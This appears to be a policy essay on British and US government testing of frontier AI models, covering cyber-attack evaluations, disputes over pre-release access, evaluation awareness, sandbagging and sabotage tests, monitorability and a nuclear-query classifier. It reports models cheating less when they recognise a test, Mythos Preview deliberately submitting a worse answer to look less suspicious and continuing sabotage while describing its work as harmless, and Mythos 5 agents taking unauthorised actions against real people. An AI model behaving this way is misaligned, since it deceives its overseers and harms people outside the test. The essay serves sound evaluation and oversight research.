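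The last estimate comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Barry of the research group Epoch AI. Irregular, an AI security firm, also found that GLM-5.3 was the best open model it had tested but still behind the leaders. The model completed three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). The House committees argue that nobody can still assume a safe six-month lead in hacking, because GLM-5.3 had matched an American model announced five months earlier. Their language is more alarming than AISI's, but the five-month gap falls within AISI's range of four to seven months.

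A government can learn a great deal about an open-weight model without its developer's consent, but it cannot study the most capable systems this way. In December 2026, AISI found that the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5, a model with access restricted by Anthropic, on new simulated networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that two newer closed models from OpenAI had already broken into the hardest network, but neither Kimi nor Mythos could.

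The comparisons with American models still required some cooperation from their developers. To measure the full hacking ability of closed models, CAISI used versions without the public product's filters, which only the developers could supply. They work with CAISI under voluntary agreements.

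## Claude Mythos in Britain: early testing by the developer's consent

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) mostly tests models that foreign companies built. It sees the most capable closed models before release only when their developers agree. In 2026 it used this access to measure how well Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could hack. In September AISI lost part of that access for several weeks.

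### An institute with money and staff but no legal powers

The British government founded AISI in November 2023, the month of the first international AI safety summit. AISI describes itself as the first state-backed organisation dedicated to making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries have since set up similar bodies, often with British help.

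*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that Bloomberg has described AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. AISI's technical team had more than 30 researchers by May 2024. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with attracting excellent technical people into government for less than companies pay, and with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release.

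AISI had begun pre-deployment testing by February 2024, and Anthropic later gave it much more than chat access to its models. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given government researchers models at several stages of development, configurations that the public never saw, and internal security information (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). The researchers tried to get around early versions of the safeguards, and Anthropic changed its defences in response to what they found.

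All of this was voluntary. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that it relies on developers' goodwill.

### The April 2026 test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and considered it too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model to about 50 companies through Project Glasswing, a programme to find and repair flaws in important software, and offered up to $100 million of free use. AISI published its own results that month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

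Some of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which the model must find and use a weakness in a practice system to retrieve hidden text. AISI sorts these into four levels of difficulty. Mythos Preview solved about 95% of the easiest and 85% of the next level, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. It did better on the third level than on the second, at about 93%, probably because AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder levels and only 2.5 million on the easier ones. It succeeded 73% of the time on the expert level, where no model had solved any exercise before April 2025.

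Each of these exercises tests one skill, whereas a real intruder has to combine many steps across several machines. AISI therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated company network, or "cyber range", in which the model has to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the standard set-up, in which the model runs as an agent with ordinary security tools. It repeatedly chooses an action and reads the result, while software condenses the record of earlier work so that the attempt can continue for a long time. The 32 steps fall into nine milestones, so testers can compare models that never finish by how far they got.

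Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

Ten attempts are too few to give a precise success rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker who can try again does not need a reliable model. If the true rate is 30%, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of at least one success.

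### Why the result is hard to apply to real networks

AISI gave each attempt up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more. The April figures are therefore a lower bound on what the model could do in this network, and a well-funded attacker could afford more tokens.

The network was also easier to attack than many real ones. It had no defenders watching it and lacked security software that companies often use. The model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI also started the model inside the network, so it did not have to break in, and deliberately left a route for it to find. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody had given it access, but AISI could not say whether it would succeed against a well-defended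 one.

The token limit may make the model look weaker than it is, and the missing defences make it look stronger. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so the 30% cannot be used to predict how often a real attack would work. It is more useful for comparing models tested on the same network with the same token limit.

Mythos Preview failed on AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates a site with industrial control equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network and never reached the industrial part. AISI rightly did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, since the test had hardly examined that ability.

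### What the test added to Anthropic's claims

When a company says its model is too dangerous to sell, it also advertises the model. The Decoder reports that critics thought the restrictions were overblown and recalled that OpenAI held back GPT-2, a weak model by later standards, in 2019. Some suspected the restrictions were marketing, and others thought Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more customers.

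AISI had no product to sell, and it had tested competing models on the same exercises. Mythos Preview performed about as well as GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 on the two easier levels, but differed from them on the simulated network. A government that had run only the easier tests might have sided with the critics.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then also completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, which made Mythos Preview seem less exceptional. Meanwhile, AISI had received a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, reports that this version completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The rise from three to six is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a third of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes a real improvement more likely,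 because no model had completed it before.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including AISI's, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. It also explained part of the disagreement by noting that some early comparisons had used an older version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5. The companies in Project Glasswing had received the stronger version on 7 April, so AISI's first published figures seem to describe a weaker model than the one Anthropic's partners were already using. The inspectors in Banbury had a similar problem with Huawei's code, though AISI corrected its figures within weeks.

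Anthropic had claimed a leap in finding unknown software flaws and in building attacks that use them. AISI's practice networks provide little evidence about the ability to find unknown flaws, because their weaknesses were planted for a model to find. Other evidence on this is mixed. Epoch AI found that 21 large organisations reported 262% more serious flaws in May than their 2025 baseline, but Project Glasswing had also paid for much extra searching. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was clearly better at building attacks, but that its advantage in finding flaws was less certain.

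AISI gave the public independent evidence that the model could carry out a long attack, so the critics were wrong to dismiss the whole claim. Anthropic could not have supplied independent evidence by repeating its own tests.

### Newer models and harder networks

AISI also tracks progress by the length of task a model can complete. It estimates how long a human expert would need for each of its short exercises, using timed attempts for over a third of them and experts' guesses for the rest. It then calculates the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded both trends.

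The February estimate does not depend on any one model, since leaving any one out still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Software engineering results from METR, a research non-profit, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. But the exercises had become too easy to show how capable the newest models were. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks every time, even with AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens. AISI keeps this limit low because success rates would otherwise be too high for the calculation to work.

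AISI spent five months building a harder network, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. The network has stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberate route through them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models got through the defences in every run they completed.

| Simulated network | Model | Complete attacks |
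|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would put the true success rate above about 78%, with 95% confidence. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's head, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network to hold for much longer.

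This is much stronger evidence than the April result, because the models found routes that nobody had planted. The test still fell short of a real attack on a well-run company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) notes that the network was smaller than a typical company's and had no security team on duty. A configuration error also gave the models access to some internal resources that AISI had meant to block, though they obtained no login credentials that way. AISI had switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do, not what a member of the public could get them to do.

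AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, and OpenAI released it on 17 November. Four days were enough for AISI to establish that the model could do this, but that is far fewer than the 20 business days in the EU's Code of Practice.

### The dispute over access

In June 2026 the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 through temporary export controls, but AISI could still test Mythos 5. On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for selected American organisations and did not give it to AISI. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

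British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies. But the Cabinet Office said publicly that AISI was still working closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its release.

The immediate loss was the chance to test before launch. Ticong points out that testers can still find problems afterwards, but too late for the developer to change the safeguards before release. Fable 5.1, the version on general sale, was only a partial substitute. It shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.1 but blocks some of the sensitive work that Mythos 5.1 allows, so its refusals would hide part of what the model can do.

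On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. The companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not be getting access to the new models.

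A senior American official told Politico that the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies". The argument has some merit, since a model that can break into hardened networks endangers anyone who has not yet repaired theirs, and every additional tester is another place from which it could leak. But it supports a short delay better than it supports leaving AISI out until after a launch, because British companies and public bodies also need time to repair their networks, and attackers can target them before American systems are secure.

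It is less clear that the White House request explains the case of Mythos 5.1. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied. Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners, but it gave no public reason for leaving out AISI. In August, AISI had disclosed that AI agents, most of them running on Mythos 5, had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of its hacking tests. Anthropic then paused some external hacking evaluations. AISI paused its own riskiest tests and resumed most of its work only around 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). AISI might therefore have been unable to run the most relevant tests in early September even if it had had access to Mythos 5.1.

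The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its request and that American developers could again share models with AISI before release. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carried the Reuters account, when neither the companies nor the administration had yet commented. AISI's later tests support the report. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra a week before its release. As part of its work on how models behave, it also tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic announced in November.

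### Competence does not guarantee access

AISI's staff knew as much about testing in September as they had in April. The August incident had exposed weaknesses in AISI's security, but no reported account of the American request mentions them. The official's explanation was about the companies' nationality, which AISI could not change. AISI's skill gives developers a reason to cooperate, since they get useful findings about their own models, but a request from their own government can outweigh it.

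British politicians disagree about whether a law would help. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among the gaps in British law. But in December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls to make independent testing compulsory, arguing that Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). His position is compatible with the October clause,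 since the government could hold a power to test without requiring a test of every model.

Reynolds is right that Britain has limited leverage over companies that can do without its market. The weakness in his argument is that AISI lost access in September even though Britain had no law making testing a condition of sale. Such a law would have given Britain some leverage over Fable 5.1, if Anthropic wanted to keep its British customers, but none over Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was offering only to American organisations.

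## Models that recognise a test: what Britain's evaluators found

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest practice network in all twelve runs, which shows that it had the skill to do so whether or not it recognised the test. Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to interpret. A model passes them by not deceiving anyone or sabotaging their work when it has the chance, but it could hold back only while it suspects a test and behave differently in use. Testers therefore also need to know whether the model thought the situation was real.

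Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. The model may write its suspicion down, or the suspicion may show only in its internal activity. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test, and a model that sandbags without being told to presumably has to recognise the test first. Awareness does no harm by itself. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. A government could trust tests of an invariant model however often the model recognised them.

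### Does awareness change behaviour?

The clearest demonstration that recognising a test can change a model's behaviour comes from a small experiment. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat, and the model cheated in 34% of runs. Adding an opening sentence that identified the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced the rate to 7%. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

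The experiment took a couple of days and covered one task. The added sentence may also have worked partly as a hint to play fair, which is different from a model working out that it is in a test. But peralice also found that Fable 5.2 rarely cheated in most of a larger set of honeypots, but did cheat on a task from an ordinary coding benchmark that happened to have an exploitable flaw. If that pattern holds, a tester who relied on honeypots would overrate the model's honesty.

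In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript for awareness of being tested, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence links that awareness to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts scored that high, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. But cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much, so the figures do not prove that awareness changes behaviour nearly half the time.

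Models can also behave worse when they believe a situation is artificial. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to replay the hacking test in which Mythos 5 had targeted real people. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that it was in a simulation. That seems right, since a model that mistakes real people for simulated ones can harm them.

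Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test caused the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either cause would produce the same clean transcripts, so repeating the test would not settle the disagreement.

### Looking for deliberate underperformance

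There is less evidence of sandbagging. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that models could sometimes underperform strategically when told to, but it had no evidence that they tried to do so spontaneously, according to the law firm CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026). Four months later, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on Mythos Preview, described a case in which the model produced several answers to an AI research task that all scored unfairly well, then deliberately submitted a worse one to look less suspicious. The case is borderline because the model lowered its own score, but more to disguise a dubious result than to hide an ability.

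Anthropic thought it unlikely that sandbagging had distorted its other results, because scores on the tests most vulnerable to sandbagging had risen plausibly from one generation of models to the next. To fake that trend, Mythos Preview would have had to aim for scores slightly above its predecessors', probably without mentioning this in its reasoning. Anthropic could not rule this out, however, because it had not retrained the model on those tasks to bring out any withheld ability. For some of the tests, it expected simple retraining to produce unrealistically high scores.

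AISI has worked on detecting sandbagging directly. A tester can have a second model read the first model's answers, or can train a probe, a small program that looks for signs of deception in the first model's internal activity. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that AISI's probes did well at first, while the second model did worse as the tasks got harder. The probes also did worse on larger models and harder tasks.

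AISI also tested ten detection methods in an "auditing game", published in December 2025. In an auditing game, one team prepares a set of models, some with a hidden flaw, and another team has to work out which ones have it. The advantage is that the first team knows which models are flawed, whereas nobody knows this about a newly trained commercial model. But because the first team designed the flaw, a method that finds it may still miss a model that learned to sandbag by accident during training.

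### Would a model sabotage safety research?

AI companies increasingly use their own models as research assistants, including for research on making later models safe. A model that objected to the purpose of such research could deliberately do the work slightly badly, and the company might never notice. AISI has studied this kind of misbehaviour in particular detail.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. A typical task was to produce training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself. In some scenarios, the model to be corrected was the tested model itself. A second AI model played the user and invented the results of any tool the tested model called. It could also rewind the conversation and try another approach if the tested model refused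 or wrote that it was in a test.

The standard software for such tests, Petri, often produced suspiciously convenient tools and obviously fake replies. AISI therefore inspected the requests that Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, sends to the company's servers, and built an imitation of the assistant. To check how convincing the imitation was, the researchers took records of AISI's own staff using Claude Code, ran similar tasks through the imitation, and asked models which of two transcripts came from a test. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

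The sabotage scenarios still stood out to the models because they involved unusually sensitive work. Souly and colleagues distinguish awareness caused by an unrealistic environment from awareness caused by the task itself. Better simulation can reduce the first, but the second may be unavoidable when testers use high-stakes tasks that companies do not yet give to models. This matters less if companies later assign such tasks, because a model would then be just as suspicious in real use and the test would still be representative.

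AISI found no sabotage by any of the four models. An automated grader flagged a few transcripts, but those that people reviewed were all false alarms. Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned in writing first, and the pre-release Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, but AISI could not read GPT-5's reasoning, so this is little evidence that it did not suspect a test. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also frequently refused the work, so they had no chance to sabotage it in those cases.

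In April 2026, AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reported a larger round of tests, covering 297 scenarios and four Claude models, including pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. Those two almost never refused, and AISI again found no spontaneous sabotage. If the scenarios were independent, 297 runs without sabotage would put the failure rate below about 1% by the rule of three. But the scenarios combine a limited number of research goals and methods, so the real bound is higher. All four models could also reliably tell the scenarios from real use when asked.

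In a second test, AISI gave the model a record of earlier work in which a sabotage attempt had already begun. The model could then correct the problem or continue the sabotage.

| Model | Share of cases in which it actively continued the sabotage |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 4% |
| Opus 4.6 | 3% |
| Opus 4.7 | 0% |

In 65% of cases where Mythos Preview continued a record that included reasoning about sabotage, it presented its work to the user as harmless while reasoning otherwise. The rate for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 was 5–8%. AISI could measure this only because it could read the models' reasoning.

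*What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) takes this as a sign of scheming. AISI is more cautious, because a model at work would seldom be halfway through a sabotage attempt, except perhaps when it takes over a task from another model, and because nobody knows whether a model that continues sabotage is more likely to start it. AISI's caution is justified, but the second test revealed differences between four models that had looked equally clean in the first.

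### Models are becoming harder to monitor

If tests before release cannot settle how a model behaves, someone has to keep monitoring it afterwards. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell, from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026 *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how monitorability might change, and AISI began tracking it in pre-release tests. By December *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) had concluded that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

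One of these properties is that models need to write down their reasoning to solve hard problems. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra could, without showing any work, solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student competitor about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Such a model can presumably also consider whether it is in a test without writing that down. AISI also found that recent models were better than earlier ones at avoiding detection in simulated tests of oversight.

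AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents the findings for a general audience. The most awkward finding for AISI's own work is that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In April, Anthropic had found that Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. The figures come from different tests by different testers, so comparing them gives only a rough sign of a trend. OpenAI has also reported that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

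### What is left of 300 clean runs

Suppose a model passes all 300 behavioural tests but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them. In the worst case, it always behaves perfectly when it suspects a test, so those 288 runs give no information about how it behaves when it believes a situation is real. That leaves 12 informative runs. A model with failure rate *p* passes 12 independent runs with probability (1 − *p*)¹², which falls to 5% when *p* is about 22%. The 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate therefore rises from about 1% to about 22%. Testers would need about 7,500 runs to get 300 in which the model did not suspect a test.

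This is an illustration and not an estimate for Mythos 5.2, since a model that suspects a test may not act on the suspicion. If the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, all 300 runs count and the bound stays at 1%. If the testers discard only 43% of the runs, the share in which Anthropic's audits connected awareness to a choice, 171 remain and the bound is about 1.7%. The 22% bound could also be too low, because the model may have recognised some of the 12 remaining tests without leaving any sign of it. The bound could be anywhere from 1% to 22% or more, depending on how often suspicion changes behaviour, which is the figure cheema wants Anthropic to publish.

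### What developers could provide

Developers could start by letting government testers read the model's reasoning. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper from OpenAI, notes that reasoning can reveal whether a model knows it is being evaluated and whether that changes its behaviour. Anthropic already gives AISI this access. But models do not write everything down, and 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once told that a monitor was watching. Training can also distort what a model writes. During Mythos Preview's training, a technical error let the system that scores answers see the model's reasoning in 8% of episodes, and Anthropic does not know whether this had a significant effect. A government would therefore also need to know how the developer trained the model.

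Access to a model's internals could reveal suspicions of being tested that the model does not write down. Verma and Tkeshelashvili describe a training episode in which Anthropic's tools found Mythos Preview reasoning about its grader, though its written notes showed no such reasoning. Testers might also be able to suppress the internal signs of awareness, rerun the same scenario and see whether the model behaves worse, which would come close to measuring the missing figure. It is hard to know, however, whether the tools read the model correctly. AISI's probes performed worse on larger models, which are the ones a government most needs to check.

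Testing earlier versions of the model would help with the dispute over whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they recognise tests. If bad behaviour disappeared at a stage of training when test awareness had hardly changed, better training is the likelier explanation. If both changed together, the comparison cannot separate the two explanations. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili, nearly all the severe incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier internal versions, so a tester who saw only the final model would have missed them. But an earlier version is a different model, so its behaviour is only indirect evidence about the one on sale. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview, it gave less weight than usual to its experience with older models because the jump in ability was so large.

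A government would learn most about how a model behaves outside tests from records of real use. AISI had only its own staff's coding sessions, all with Sonnet 4.5, while a developer can draw on its customers' use and its own. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before deploying Mythos Preview widely inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only in the monitored use that followed. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should depend less on tests before release and more on gradual deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation.

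These records are available only after the model is in use, and they may contain few of the high-stakes situations that matter most. Anthropic concedes that a misaligned model could in principle do nothing noticeable for many months, so a clean record would not be sufficient evidence of alignment, though it considers this very unlikely for models up to Opus 4.6. Customers' conversations are also private, so a government would probably see only a sample chosen by the developer.

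## Nuclear safeguards and joint security testing: what the two sides found together

Developers also lack information they need to judge their own models. A chatbot's answer about nuclear weapons could be textbook physics or a US government secret, and an engineer without a security clearance may not be able to tell which. The people who can tell work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear stockpile, and for the Department's laboratories. After a week in the Bay Area with a group of nuclear policy professionals, Murphy wrote *Two Black Boxes*, which argues that AI developers and nuclear policymakers urgently need to understand each other's fields better.

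### How NNSA and Anthropic built a nuclear filter

In April 2024 NNSA began to assess whether Anthropic's Claude models could help with the spread of nuclear weapons. That October President Biden called on the Energy Department and other agencies to run AI safety tests in classified settings, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude in a secure environment. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it and NNSA had built a filter.

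The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. It labels conversations about nuclear subjects as concerning or benign. Anthropic wrote that the limits on what each side could share were harder to deal with than the technical work. NNSA could not explain everything that made a question dangerous because some of what it knew was classified, and Anthropic could not offer its users' conversations as test material because it had to protect their data.

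NNSA wrote a list of warning signs that separate questions about building weapons from questions about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It kept the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and they used the list to build the classifier. Anthropic then used example prompts from NNSA to generate synthetic ones, some harmful and some benign. It ran these through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process.

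This let Anthropic and NNSA check the filter without exchanging secrets or private conversations. But Anthropic could not see the classified knowledge behind the list, so it still had to trust that the list covered the right dangers. NNSA also had to rely on Anthropic's description of how the filter performed with real customers.

### What the test figures mean

In preliminary testing, the filter detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. The test used more than 300 prompts, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

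These figures imply that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. The filter's only errors were the 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed, which made up 3.8% of all prompts, and 0.038 / 0.052 is about 0.73. In a set of 300, there would have been about 220 harmful prompts, of which the filter missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 benign ones. By the rule of three, no false alarms in 80 attempts is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of nearly 4%.

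A false-alarm rate far below 4% could still cause trouble, because almost everyone who asks about nuclear weapons is harmless. Suppose 100,000 harmless conversations and ten dangerous ones touch on the subject. The filter would catch about nine of the dangerous ones. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag 1,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be genuine. With a rate of one in 10,000, about half the flags would be genuine. The published test results are consistent with either rate.

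The prompts were also easier to classify than real conversations. Anthropic acknowledged that they were clear examples of harmful and benign exchanges, while real traffic was "more complex and surprising". Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reports that Anthropic used the synthetic prompts both to train and to test the classifier. If it used the same prompts for both, the scores are probably too high.

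Anthropic had already run the filter on a limited share of Claude's traffic, where it produced some false alarms. When events in the Middle East drew attention to nuclear weapons, the filter flagged people who were only discussing the news. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This was a fair surprise test, but the prompts were deliberately written to look dangerous. Anthropic's announcement gave no false-alarm rate for real use, and nobody can count the dangerous conversations that the filter missed.

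Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, has a background in nuclear safety and calls the promise that Claude won't help anyone build a bomb "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the filter is pointless if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. She is right that a model can't leak a secret it never learned, but it might still help by organising public information. *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for the US Congress, found that chatbots could turn existing information into workable plans for conventional attacks within hours instead of weeks or months. A filter can also alert the company to someone trying to build a weapon, even if the model's answers are useless. NNSA's year of testing may have shown how much Claude could add to public knowledge,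 but Anthropic's announcement gave no results from it.

### What became of the nuclear work

Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, so that other developers could build similar filters with NNSA. The Forum's AI-Nuclear Workstream now brings companies together with nuclear experts, but it publishes material only after careful review because details could help someone build a weapon. Outsiders therefore have little chance of learning how well any such filter works.

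The partnership ran into an unrelated dispute over Anthropic's refusal to drop its rules against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the Trump administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (O'Brien and Toropin, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*, 2026). The agencies had six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson told Salem that the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and all its uses of the technology (*Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, 2026).

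The review's outcome is unclear. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, has sections on chemical and biological risks but none on nuclear ones. This is weak evidence that the nuclear testing stopped, since the results might be too sensitive for a public document. Anthropic could also have kept running the filter without NNSA, but it would have needed the agency to tell it about new warning signs.

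Other parts of the government kept working with the company. In June 2026 an American official said that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in classified government systems, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had told a hearing that the model broke into almost all of them within hours, citing the head of the National Security Agency. The agency declined to comment. If Warner's account is right, the government learned from a private company's model how vulnerable its own classified systems were.

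### Joint security tests in 2025

CAISI and AISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's products under voluntary agreements. The testers tried to defeat the products' defences, and the companies fixed the weaknesses the testers found. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) and Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), both published on 12 September, describe the work.

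| Tester and target | Access | Period | Reported speed of repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI: the security of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent | An early version, then the released product | From July 2025 | One business day |
| AISI: OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 | Prototype safeguards, models without some of their refusals, internal policies, the written reasoning of OpenAI's monitoring models | From May 2025, through the releases in July and August | No general figure |
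| CAISI and AISI: Anthropic's filters against jailbreaks, on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Prototype filters and their scores, models with anything from no protection to all of it, design documents, lists of known weaknesses | About a year, before and after release | No general figure |

Most of this access falls between AL1 and AL2 on the scale that Charnock and colleagues later proposed. The testers saw much of how the safeguards worked, but neither company mentioned letting them retrain a model.

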